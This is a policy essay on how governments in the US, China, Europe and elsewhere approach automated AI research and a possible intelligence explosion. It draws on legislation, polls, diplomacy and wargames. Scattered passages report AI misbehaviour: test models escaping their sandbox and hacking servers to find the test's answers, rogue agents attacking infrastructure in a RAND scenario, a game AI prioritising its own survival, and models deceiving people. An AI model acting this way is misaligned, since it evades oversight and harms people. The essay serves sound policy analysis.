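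The list of precursor abilities may be the bill's most important part, and its most difficult. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the list includes helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions. A ban on superintelligence alone might come too late, because nobody may know a system qualifies until it exists. The list would let the government act earlier. But current models can already deceive people in some tests, so a strict reading might outlaw products that millions of people use. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that wants a deal with China to end the race, praised the sponsors but called for a more measured approach.

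Representative Ro Khanna of California has proposed the bill that deals most directly with an intelligence explosion. According to Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, it would ban models that recursively improve themselves, or that change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls without human involvement. The ban would last until federal safeguards exist and a new agency approves the activity. The agency would license the training of frontier models and place auditors inside every frontier company. Employees who disabled a kill switch or a containment system would face criminal penalties.

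The law's effect would depend a lot on how it defined self-improvement. At Anthropic, people still supervise even the research that Claude leads. If the ban applied only to AI that improved itself fully autonomously, a company might avoid it by having a person approve each step, even if that person had no time to check anything. A broader definition could cover an engineer who uses a coding assistant. The licensing system might handle this better than the ban, since officials could look at how a company worked in practice and set conditions.

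The third idea is a joint select committee, a temporary body with members from both the House and the Senate. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, argues for one in *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, which treats automated AI research as a serious and urgent threat. Such a committee could gather evidence and write a bill on issues normally split among several committees, but both chambers would have to vote to create it. It could also fail, as the 2011 joint select committee on reducing the budget deficit did when its members couldn't agree on a plan.

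The Sanders and Casar bill had little chance of passing the Republican Congress of 2026. Democrats then won the November midterm elections, which helps the bill's supporters because a party with a majority in a chamber can hold hearings, demand documents from companies and bring bills to a vote. Bills that haven't passed will lapse when the new Congress begins in January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The main obstacle is still Trump, who can veto whatever passes both chambers, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each. Unless he changes his mind or many Republicans support a ban, one is unlikely before his term ends in January 2029. Casar seems to have adjusted to this, and in November he called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress.

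Support for limits doesn't follow party lines neatly. Steve Bannon, who once worked in Trump's White House, attended the same AI conference as Sanders in September. Several Democrats who might run for president in 2028 have proposed their own plans, most less drastic than a ban. California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered officials to speed up a state law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies. Trump's December 2025 order was meant to discourage state laws of this kind.

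### What the public wants

Most Americans prefer safety to speed on AI when pollsters ask them to choose. In spring 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with competition against China, surveyed 3,128 adults. They asked whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that means fewer rules. Eighty percent chose the rules and 9% chose speed.

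The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, asked 2,000 adults about "superhuman" AI that autumn. Sixty-four percent said it should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5% supported fast development without regulation.

The two organisations have quite different aims, so their agreement is reassuring. However, both surveys came before the events of 2026, and the questions I have described leave out Trump and Johnson's main argument, that China might win.

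Much of the anger about AI in the midterm campaign was also about data centres, farmland and electricity bills. A voter who opposes a nearby data centre may have no opinion about recursive self-improvement. The polls suggest that a president who slowed AI down would have public support at first, but they can't show how long that support would last if China seemed to be catching up.

### Pursuit, competition or permission?

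The best argument that the government is deliberately pursuing an intelligence explosion is that its leaders have heard about the risks and the administration has still rejected limits. Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*, a scenario in which automated AI research leads to superintelligence. He said he didn't know whether America could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, because China might not. Since then, the heads of the leading companies have publicly asked for limits, and Trump has turned them down. He describes AI as a contest with only one winner. His administration has also removed restraints, which would count as pursuing an intelligence explosion if it did so to let a runaway speed-up continue.

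The case is weakest on that last condition, because nearly everything this administration has done would also make sense if it expected AI progress to stay steady. Data centres bring investment, and companies dislike having to follow fifty sets of state rules. Staying ahead of China would bring military and economic advantages even if progress were steady.

Leading figures in the US government also don't seem to believe in an intelligence explosion. In August 2025 Sacks wrote on X that predictions of a rapid takeoff had been wrong, because the leading models were clustering at similar levels instead of one improving itself far beyond the rest. Trump says the feared outcomes won't happen. Politicians don't always say what they think, but the government's actions are consistent with these statements. It has signed a one-page voluntary accord. If it expected an explosion and wanted to control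 one, it would probably guard the laboratories closely and reserve compute for the work, as Aschenbrenner predicted it would by 2027 or 2028.

The best explanation of the administration's statements is therefore that it wants to lead in AI but doesn't expect an intelligence explosion. It neither directs nor restricts automated AI research, which suggests that it permits this research by default. That is consistent with its statements, since officials who expect ordinary progress have no reason to treat this research differently from any other. But "default" has been less accurate since September, because the president has now heard the request for limits and refused it.

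His refusal depends partly on a factual belief that could change. Sacks admitted to the companies, "I don't see what you see in the lab". Roosevelt's government quickly changed its mind about the atomic bomb after Oliphant's visit. A president who became convinced that an intelligence explosion was close might accept Amodei's limits, or might order the crash programme that the commission wanted in 2024 if they still believed that whoever wins AI wins.

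## What do China and other governments want?

China's leaders appear to want AI throughout the economy, a leading position in the technology and firm Party control over it. Little in their public policy suggests they want AI to take over AI research and set off an intelligence explosion. But some of the country's largest AI companies openly want something close to that, and Beijing hasn't stopped them. Beijing has also dismissed American calls for a slowdown and asked for international rules that Washington rejects. Other governments have less influence over whether an explosion happens, and none appears to be seeking one.

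### AI for factories and households

China's main AI policy is AI Plus, which the State Council, the country's cabinet, set out in August 2025. *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (Cowhig, 2026) describes it as an umbrella strategy for spreading AI through the economy, government, research and everyday life, rather than a single project or fund. Its headline targets are for adoption of new AI devices and agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030.

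This plan is mainly about using AI outside AI research. One of its six areas is science and technology, which includes automating research and engineering. Some of that work could help companies automate AI research, as with the American Genesis Mission. But a government that expected AI to improve steadily would also have good reasons to adopt the plan, so it isn't evidence that China is pursuing an intelligence explosion.

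Yang (2026) defends this approach in *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么*, published in a sister journal of *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main theory journal. He describes AI as a tool of production that extends human abilities, not as a separate mind. He thinks global competition is moving from the size of models to their practical use, where China has the advantage of plentiful electricity, a complete range of industries and millions of manufacturers. Xi Jinping made a similar point to business leaders in Shenzhen on 18 November, saying that AI innovations had "empowered hundreds of trades and industries" (Stan 2026, *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump*).

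Yang also admits that China still depends on foreigners for the best training chips. A country in that position would probably emphasise applications whether or not it wanted to win a race to superintelligence. China's policy may therefore reflect what it can do as much as what it wants.

China's treatment of foreign chips is a better clue to its expectations. In September 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that China's internet regulator had told the biggest technology companies to stop buying a chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. A government that expected a decisive race within two or three years would more likely have bought every useful chip it could get. Beijing may instead have wanted to build up its own chip industry for a longer contest.

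### Is China racing to superintelligence?

Rendall and colleagues concluded in October 2026 that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They don't see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. They also quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who argues that people associated with the United States "almost entirely constructed and promoted" the story that China is in such a race. Some of these people probably believe the story, but others, especially in the technology industry, may exaggerate the threat to get the policies they want.

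Chinese companies' release of open-weight models supports this view. DeepSeek and others let anyone download and run many of their models. A government that expected one of these models to give it a decisive strategic advantage would be very unlikely to let its rivals have a copy.

However, Rendall and colleagues judge China by its public actions, and a serious state project might be secret. Most of the work they cite on this point also dates from 2025 or the spring of 2026, before AI companies' warnings became a major political issue. Even if Americans did invent the race, Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to join it if Beijing comes to believe the race is real.

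Paraná (2026) describes the same danger in *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor*, published in the Chinese state magazine *Beijing Review*. American restrictions encourage China to become self-reliant, and the resulting Chinese advances convince Washington that it needs tighter restrictions and faster development. This security dilemma could produce a race that neither government intended.

The best evidence that China would pursue an intelligence explosion comes from Chinese companies. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, told the company's annual cloud conference that AGI was only a starting point and that the ultimate goal was superintelligence. He described three stages in which AI first learns from people, then acts on its own to assist them, and finally improves itself and surpasses them. The last stage is recursive self-improvement. Alibaba had already promised to spend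 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on AI and cloud infrastructure over three years.

Other companies have since said similar things. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies now take human-level AI seriously but not yet AI far beyond it. Alibaba is an obvious exception, at least in its roadmap.

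Wu's speech may be partly marketing, because Alibaba sells computing power and has a commercial reason to predict that everybody will need much more of it. The speech also isn't government policy. But Beijing can stop a company when it wants to. In November 2020 it halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, two days before trading was due to begin. Beijing has tolerated Alibaba's roadmap, which is some evidence that officials either accept the goal or don't take it seriously.

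China wants to lead in AI. In a 2017 national plan, it set itself the goal of becoming the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, thinks Xi sees AI as a once-in-a-lifetime chance to change the technological balance of power, according to *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026). But as in the American case, wanting to lead isn't evidence of wanting an intelligence explosion. On present evidence, Rendall and colleagues' judgement seems right about the Chinese state, but it would be too reassuring if applied to China's leading companies.

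### What Chinese officials say about losing control

Xi set the official position on 17 July 2026, when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Zhang's *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系* (2026) quotes him calling for laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency responses to keep AI always under human control. In the same speech, he compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily. Qiushi's *让人工智能这匹千里马既跑得快又跑得稳* (2026), a commentary on its website, explained that AI development needs speed to avoid stagnation, but is reckless if it isn't also stable.

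Officials have to take these words seriously because nobody in China outranks Xi. But the words are general enough to justify almost any policy between a light safety test and a strict licensing system, and they don't commit anyone to slowing down.

Party publications have discussed loss of control more directly. A week after the speech, the *Qiushi* website published *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (Zhong, 2026), which discusses a hacking incident that occurred while OpenAI was testing how well two models could carry out cyberattacks. The models broke out of the test environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face's servers to look for material about the test. Zhong compared them to a student who leaves an exam to search the teacher's drawers for the answers.

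Zhong concluded that more and more people see loss of control as a real risk, but that the right response is to govern AI better rather than refuse to develop it. He also blamed the incident on America's market-led approach and its weak attention to safety. Such criticism helps Beijing whether or not its leaders fear superintelligence, so it is only modest evidence of what they believe.

A few people in China have gone further. In February, People's Daily (2026), the Party's main newspaper, interviewed Zeng Yi, an AI researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Zeng said that today's method of teaching AI human values, in which people rate its answers, would probably fail with superintelligence. He warned against an arms race and said he would rather go slightly slower with solid safety than rush ahead in a way that might doom humanity. The English version, China Daily's *Superintelligence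 development* (2026), was headlined "Better slow than sorry". Zeng was speaking as a scientist, not for the government, but the Party's newspaper chose to publish his views.

The government sounded very different on 14 September. Two days after Dario Amodei asked for a slower pace, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the American debate "fear-mongering" that would hamper good global governance of AI. His statement is official policy, unlike a newspaper interview, and it is the closest China has come to publicly refusing to slow down.

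But Guo was responding to an offer that would have required China to slow down while it was behind. Amodei wanted the two countries to agree on a speed limit while Washington kept denying China advanced chips. *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* reports that people in China widely saw the proposal as an attempt to protect America's lead. Boris Babic, a professor at the University of Hong Kong, called Amodei's essay "self-serving editorializing". Beijing's rejection of these terms doesn't show how it would respond to an agreement that treated both countries equally.

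In the same week, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, called for more government oversight, arguing that AI threatened the Party's hold on power. The News International's *China’s spy chief reveals growing fears over AI’s impact on communist party* (2026) reported that he considered the risk immediate. His ministry has warned that AI can now produce persuasive, human-sounding text so cheaply that an opponent could flood the country with it. In *La grande peur de Xi face à l’IA*, Puel (2026) argues that China's pursuit of AI is inseparable from the need to preserve Party control.

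This fits the earlier prediction that an autocrat would prefer to develop AI under tight political control. But fear of losing control over public opinion leads to different rules than fear of losing control over AI. China's 2023 regulation on generative AI covers services offered to the public and exempts organisations that develop AI but don't offer it publicly. A company could therefore obey every rule about what its chatbot tells users while its unreleased models took over its research.

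#### The November article in *Qiushi*

The most striking Chinese statement, published in *Qiushi* on 16 November, warned that in an intelligence explosion, AI could develop goals at odds with what people expect and threaten human survival. jacquesthibs reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

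Analysts disagree about how significant the article is. The Chinese phrase for "intelligence explosion", 智能爆发, can also mean a looser "intelligence burst", so some readers may have taken it to mean rapid progress rather than AI improving itself. This makes little difference to the warning, because AI with the wrong goals could threaten human survival in either case. More importantly, it's unclear whether the article announced a change in policy or only gave the journal's own view. The article didn't call for slowing AI development.

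It does seem to mark a change in what Party publications will discuss. In June, Yang wrote that people should stop treating AI as a mysterious being and see it as a tool. The journal's July article by Wen (2026) was titled *让技术永远成为人的工具* ("Let technology forever remain a human tool"). By November, *Qiushi* was discussing the possibility that AI might not remain a tool.

The clearest proposals since then came on 1 December from Zhang, who heads the Guangxi Academy of Social Sciences. In *People's Daily*, he called for safety requirements for AI from development and testing through retirement. High-risk systems would need close monitoring, auditable records and a person able to take over. A law like this could cover automated AI research inside a company, which the 2023 regulation doesn't. But Zhang is a provincial academic official suggesting how to carry out Xi's instructions, and he too wants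 better safety without slower AI development.

Trump calls the danger a hoax, so his inaction is consistent with his stated beliefs. In China, the Party's leading journal has published a warning that an intelligence explosion might threaten human survival, yet no known Chinese law stops a company from trying to cause one. If China's leaders believe the warning and still do nothing, they will come closer than the US government to knowingly permitting an intelligence explosion.

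### Talks between Washington and Beijing

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. They didn't limit how either country developed AI.

Trump and Xi discussed AI when Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. According to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), the visit made discussion of AI between the two countries more practical. In June, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said AI should not become an arena of confrontation, as Xinhua reported in *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation* (2026).

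More specific proposals followed in mid-September, when economic officials from both countries met in New York to prepare for Xi's visit to Washington. The Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, thought Xi wanted a serious discussion about the safety of the most advanced models. But he said an agreement was a long way off because the two sides didn't yet agree on basic matters such as which models to test and how.

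Xi was in the United States from 23 to 25 September. The White House then announced a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and a channel for communicating about incidents. According to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026), the White House didn't explain what would count as an incident. It also said both leaders had agreed to use Trump's new name for AI, "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry was more guarded, saying it "respects" the term (CNA, *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI*, 2026).

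The Chinese account of the September meeting was also vaguer. In Paraná's summary, the leaders agreed to make good use of existing channels for discussing AI and to work together to prevent its misuse. He attributes the news about an incident mechanism to American officials.

Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, quickly set a limit on the talks. He wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and that the United States rejected any globalist scheme of control. The administration has also asked the G20, the group of major economies, not to govern AI. This position conflicts directly with Xi's main request, made in a July speech, for shared rules and technical standards. *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world* (Ng and Chan, 2026) describes the speech as an appeal for a "symphony of global cooperation".

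Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Xi asked the two countries to coordinate on AI security risks and keep the technology under human control. Trump said that AI had harmful elements that needed careful management, but he opposed any global regulation that might stifle it. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting describes no specific safety mechanism.

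The next day Trump told reporters that he and Xi "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent added that they had agreed people should stay involved in military decisions. If China confirms this, the agreement would extend the 2024 understanding well beyond nuclear weapons. But jacquesthibs found little further detail in China's short record of the meeting.

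This is where the two governments stood in early December:

| Subject | American position | Chinese position | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular dialogue | Announced in September | Agreed to make good use of dialogue | Any binding result |
| Incident channel | Announced in September | Has shown interest, but in vaguer terms | A definition of an incident |
| Joint guardrails | Trump says Xi agreed | Wants coordination to keep AI under human control | What the guardrails are |
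| People in military decisions | Bessent says both sides agreed | Little public detail | A shared text |
| International rules | Rejected | Wanted | Agreement on the principle |
| Slower AI development | Rejected | Dismissed American calls for it | Nearly everything |

An incident channel could still prevent a disaster. If a Chinese AI system escaped and attacked American computers, China could use the channel to explain that it hadn't ordered the attack. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline for similar reasons in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. But an incident channel wouldn't limit automated AI research, just as the hotline didn't limit nuclear weapons. An intelligence explosion might not produce an incident until it was well advanced, because a company whose AI was improving quickly and working as intended would have nothing to report.

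The talks are useful evidence of what each government wants. Neither Trump nor Xi has said publicly that he would stop if the other did, and neither has offered inspections. China has asked for rules but has not accepted a slowdown, while the United States has agreed only to talk. Either government could be hiding what it really wants before a negotiation, but neither has made an offer that the other could test.

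### Europe, Britain and the middle powers

Governments outside the two leading countries have different incentives. A country with no chance of winning the race would share the risk of catastrophe but not the winner's advantage. It should prefer a mutual pause even if it thinks a catastrophe would be only moderately bad, unless it cares a great deal about which side wins. Some American allies do care, and might prefer an American victory to a pause they expect China to break.

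The European Union has the strongest relevant law. Under its AI Act, companies that sell the most capable general-purpose models in Europe have to assess and reduce serious risks, including loss of control, according to the accompanying code of practice. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies that break these rules up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. It can also restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market.

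The EU's AI Act gives European officials influence over any company that wants European customers. But its duties generally begin when a company puts a model on the market, and it largely leaves out models that a company uses only internally. An American company could use its best automated researcher internally and sell Europeans a weaker model. Like China's 2023 regulation, the Act mainly covers products, while an intelligence explosion would probably begin with a model that wasn't for sale.

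Zhong criticises the EU for regulating so strictly that it holds back innovation. European leaders have worried about this too, and have invested in data centres to make the continent less dependent on American technology. They are trying to catch up rather than to start an intelligence explosion, but this policy could make them less willing to forbid one if Europe had a leading AI company of its own.

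The United Kingdom has less market power but more technical knowledge than most countries. Its AI Security Institute has tested frontier models since 2023, mostly by agreement with the companies. Google DeepMind is based in London, so Parliament could regulate some of the people who do frontier research. But the company could move much of that work to the United States, and a British government would have to weigh that loss against a small effect on the global pace of AI development.

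Some middle powers have a stronger bargaining position because their companies make hardware that advanced AI depends on. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Taiwan makes most of those chips, and South Korean companies make much of the memory used with them. In return for their cooperation, these governments could ask for concessions such as inspections, a share of the benefits or a promise that the leading country won't use its AI against them.

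This kind of pressure works slowly because companies could keep using the chips they already have. A refusal to supply new machines might not hurt them until a software explosion was well under way. The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea also depend on the United States for their security, which makes it hard for them to threaten American companies. They could more easily support an agreement between the two leading powers than force one.

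Poorer countries mostly want access to AI. China has offered developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years and plans to bring an AI weather-warning system to 30 countries. These offers may win support for Beijing's preferred rules, but they have little to do with an intelligence explosion.

Nearly every government can take part in the United Nations' work on AI. In August 2025 the General Assembly decided to create an independent scientific panel and a regular global dialogue on governing AI. The panel could give smaller countries evidence they would have trouble gathering on their own, but it can't inspect a company or stop a training run. In an interview with People's Daily, Zeng Yi called for an international body with real power to act. The current American government would almost certainly reject such a body.

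These countries matter even though none is close to building superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 projects working on AGI in 37 countries, some run by people who dismissed concerns about safety. That number is less alarming than it looks, because most of the projects had far less computing power than today's frontier companies. But Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. A deal between the United States and China might therefore cover every serious competitor now but leave out several in ten years.

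## Could a government end up in one without deciding to?

A government could end up in an intelligence explosion without deciding to, because companies can automate their research in small steps that need nobody's permission. Officials might not realise which step mattered until long afterwards. This is drift, the third possible outcome besides pursuit and restraint. A government could drift even while spending years arguing with AI companies about military contracts, chip exports and state laws, if it never decided whether to let AI run AI research.

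### One task at a time

Companies first give AI the tasks that are easiest to check, such as writing code and fixing bugs. At the July 2025 CSET workshop, a machine learning researcher said that AI models could do some well-chosen tasks in 30 minutes that would have taken him hours. An employee of a frontier company had used internal AI tools to make about a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have made himself. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026) reports that each new generation of models takes on tasks that previously needed a person. Managers can approve of these time savings without having a theory of superintelligence, and a manager who refused them would fall behind competitors.

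AI also takes over some of the checking. Companies already use language models on a massive scale to filter training data and grade answers. Toner and colleagues expect that as AI does more of the research, people will be able to follow fewer of its results and will have less time to review them.

It's hard to say which step would be the dangerous one. The work left to people limits the speed of research, so even if AI did its own share instantly, research would speed up only this much:

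| Share of the work AI does | Speed of research |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 80% | 5 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 95% | 20 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

If automated work took no time, automating the first half of the work would double the speed, and so would going from 90% to 95%. An official who had seen the first half automated with little disruption might reasonably expect the second half to be similar. Real AI systems take time and need compute, so the actual speed-ups would be smaller, but the last steps would still matter most.

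The Federation of American Scientists (2026) brought together security experts and policymakers, including Representatives Bill Foster and Ted Lieu, to discuss the risks of very capable AI. The participants broadly agreed that these risks grow as systems gain abilities and don't depend on a single technological milestone. That is probably right, but it makes planning awkward for a government, because laws and emergency plans usually need a specific event to trigger them.

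Officials may also be looking at outdated models, since companies use new ones internally first. Toner and colleagues think the gap between internal and public models could widen if research speeds up. A company whose best model outperforms its human researchers has a good reason to keep that model from competitors. Officials might then see few effects until the resulting systems started operating outside the company.

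Meanwhile, government agencies come to depend on the same companies. According to OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework*, frontier companies work with a federal testing centre to evaluate models before release. OpenAI's *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (2026) offers to help oversight bodies develop the expertise and tools to supervise the government's use of AI. This may well improve oversight, but the overseers would be learning about AI from a company that sells it to the agencies they oversee. Once an agency relies on a company's models to stop cyberattacks, a limit on the company's research also delays the agency's next upgrade. The effect of such dependence on officials' decisions is the most speculative step in the argument, because nobody seems to have measured it.

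### What officials would have to notice

Participants in the CSET workshop suggested three kinds of evidence that would help officials see how far automation had gone:

| Evidence | Examples | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Broad abilities | Finishing tasks that take people months, handling messy tasks, learning on the job | Hard to define, and only indirectly about AI research |
| Tests of AI research skills | Engineering, running experiments, coming up with ideas, setting strategy | Rarely match real working conditions |
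| Activity inside companies | Size of the tasks staff delegate, spending, hiring, lead of internal models over public ones, pace of progress | Often arrives late, and companies may keep it secret |

The research skills in the second row are ordered by level, from engineering at the bottom to strategy at the top. Full automation requires AI to reach the top level, but Toner and colleagues knew of no benchmarks for the highest two. There may therefore be little direct evidence of progress at those levels until shortly before full automation. Toner and colleagues suggest measuring how quickly AI moves from one level to the next, which would give at least some warning. Hiring is a poor warning sign, since AI could sideline a company's researchers before the company changed whom it hired or fired.

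Some of this evidence has become available since the workshop, through Anthropic's estimates and METR's investigation, but both cover a single company.

Better data might not settle the matter. The feedback might speed itself up, fade, or stall on tasks that AI can't do. Toner and colleagues also describe a future in which people remain central, even if progress is fast, because they keep finding new kinds of work that AI can't yet do. In all four cases, AI's share of existing research tasks rises at first. So an official can't use the sharp rise in Claude's share of Anthropic's research during 2026 to tell which one is happening.

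People with strong views can also explain away evidence that seems to contradict them. When a model struggles to use a mouse and keyboard, a sceptic may see a sign of limited general intelligence, while someone who expects an explosion may blame clumsy software that engineers will soon fix. When AI automates another set of tasks, the sceptic can reply that those tasks were unusually easy to describe and check. Toner and colleagues conclude that an intelligence explosion may be difficult to detect in advance or rule out.

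The participants broadly agreed that an intelligence explosion is possible and that governments should prepare for it now. Some thought officials might have more time than the pace of research suggests, because an AI that excels at AI research may still need real-world data, or slow trial and error, before it can do much in medicine, manufacturing or war. Others thought its abilities would obviously carry over to those fields.

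### Could a law arrive in time?

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The Act came into force in August 2024, but the Commission could not enforce the rules on general-purpose models until August 2026, more than five years after the proposal. California was quicker with SB 53, which requires frontier companies to disclose how they manage serious risks. The governor signed it in 2025, about nine months after it was introduced, though he had vetoed a stricter bill the year before.

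In the calculation by Chan and colleagues, progress reaches ten times today's pace about 17 months after AI fully automates the research. Legislators wouldn't have all of those months, because someone would have to convince them first. On the same assumptions, this is how much time they would have:

| Pace of progress when officials are convinced | Months since full automation | Months left before the tenfold pace |
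|---|---|---|
| 2 times today's | 9.4 | 7.5 |
| 4 times today's | 14.1 | 2.8 |
| 6 times today's | 15.6 | 1.3 |

A legislature that started work on a law when the pace had doubled, and moved as quickly as California did, would finish about six weeks after the pace had increased tenfold. A doubling is also not a very clear warning. METR's central estimate for Anthropic in autumn 2026 was roughly a doubling, well before full automation, and no federal law followed. If r, the returns to research effort, is below 1, an ordinary legislative timetable might be fast enough.

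### Playing it through

Several groups have asked people to play governments and companies in an AI crisis. A game can reveal options and problems that planners have missed, but it is weak evidence about what real governments would do. The players risk nothing, they have usually volunteered, and the designers decide what can happen.

Intelligence Rising began in 2018 as a free-form exercise and became a more structured tabletop game the next year. Its facilitators ran 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), four teams typically play governments, such as those of China and the United States, and companies, such as OpenAI or DeepSeek. A game takes four or five hours. Players often made international agreements but had trouble maintaining them. The game can't show whether governments would want an intelligence explosion, because every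 team starts out trying to develop radically transformative AI.

The research organisation RAND has run a larger series called Day After AGI. Girven, who works on it, counts 52 runs of nine scenarios. In a typical run, ten to sixteen people play the senior officials who advise the American president on national security. Over two hours and two turns, a facilitator asks them what the president should do.

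One of these scenarios closely resembles the choice about an intelligence explosion. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes how players first learn that China has begun a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months, and then that an American company claims to have already reached AGI and wants the government's help. Over six runs, players who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American AI or obstruct the Chinese programme, while those who worried most about safety were willing to give up some of America's advantage for an understanding with China. Players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted more aggressive action, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures.

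So the players were divided between pursuit and restraint, much as the payoff models would predict. Drift hardly came up, but it had little chance to. The players knew from the scenario that AGI was at stake and were in a meeting to decide about it, whereas a drifting government might never hold that meeting.

In another RAND scenario, a cyberattack takes over vehicles, drones and water and power systems, and kills 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later, players learn that AI agents outside anybody's control carried it out. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs with 50 players, 17 of them current or former government officials and the rest analysts. The players wanted to shut down infected machines but doubted that the government could. They also thought the government might need the AI companies' help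 to understand the agents, because most of the experts work there. RAND designed the series on the assumption that American policy is more likely to develop through crises than through rules made in advance. This seems plausible, but it wasn't a finding of the games.

Officials in three European table-top games had trouble deciding whether they were in a crisis. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, describe one session each in Germany, the Netherlands and France, with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional model, FlowGPT, for cyberattacks, and the players' government had funded its developer. The players had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing. They had to rely on the developer's account of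 the risks, and acting against the company meant admitting that the government had made a mistake. The designers wrote these difficulties into the scenario, so the games don't show how common they are. Still, a government that can't decide whether a wave of cyberattacks is a crisis would probably have more trouble with an intelligence explosion that hadn't hurt anybody yet.

### AI 2027

The best-known story of a government getting involved late is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting organisation, published in April 2025. It follows OpenBrain, an invented American company that uses each of its models to help build the next. By the time a leaked memo about the danger causes a public outcry, AI has already taken over most of OpenBrain's research. Government officials then join the company's leaders on an oversight committee. In one ending, the committee presses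 on and people lose control of AI. In the other, it slows down, and safer systems eventually build a superintelligence that obeys senior company and government officials.

So even this government eventually makes a choice, but only after most of the acceleration it might have prevented has happened. The story illustrates how drift could happen, but it shouldn't count as evidence that it will, because the timing of the memo's leak and the officials' reactions are invented.

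They have also run a tabletop version more than 30 times, according to AI Futures Project's *About Us*. Each game has 8 to 14 players, who have included researchers from frontier companies, congressional staff and journalists. Most games end with superintelligence. Governments are sometimes "asleep at the wheel" and cede power to the leading company, and a few games have ended in a world war.

The game's starting point makes superintelligence much more likely. An American company has already built an AI that codes better than any person, China has stolen it, and research is speeding up in both countries. The designers start there partly because they think major government intervention is unlikely any earlier, so the game assumes that governments drift through the early stage. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler describes a game with about a dozen players in which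 AI abilities advanced at the pace of the original scenario. Adler played the AI and rolled dice to determine its values, which led it to put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity.

Changing the government's beliefs can change who wins. In one game, the American president was unusually competent and alarmed about AI, the countries agreed on a pause, and the humans won easily. In another, only China's government was unusually competent and alarmed. It had little to offer the United States, which was ahead and unworried, and the AI systems won easily. Each of these setups was played only once, but the results suggest that the usual ending depends on how worried the American government is, as well as on the technology.

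The timetable of *AI 2027* has held up moderately well. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* puts progress in 2025 at 58–66% of the predicted pace. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median forecast from late 2029 to mid-2028 for the arrival of AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. Neither the grading nor the revised forecast tests the scenario's predictions about governments.

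### What could make a government decide?

Governments can act quickly once they are alarmed. Congress passed the Patriot Act, a long and complicated security law, within 45 days of the attacks of 11 September 2001. The temporary ban on two Anthropic models in June 2026 needed no new law. A frightened government might therefore stop an explosion in the final few months, if it understood what was happening and had a workable order to give.

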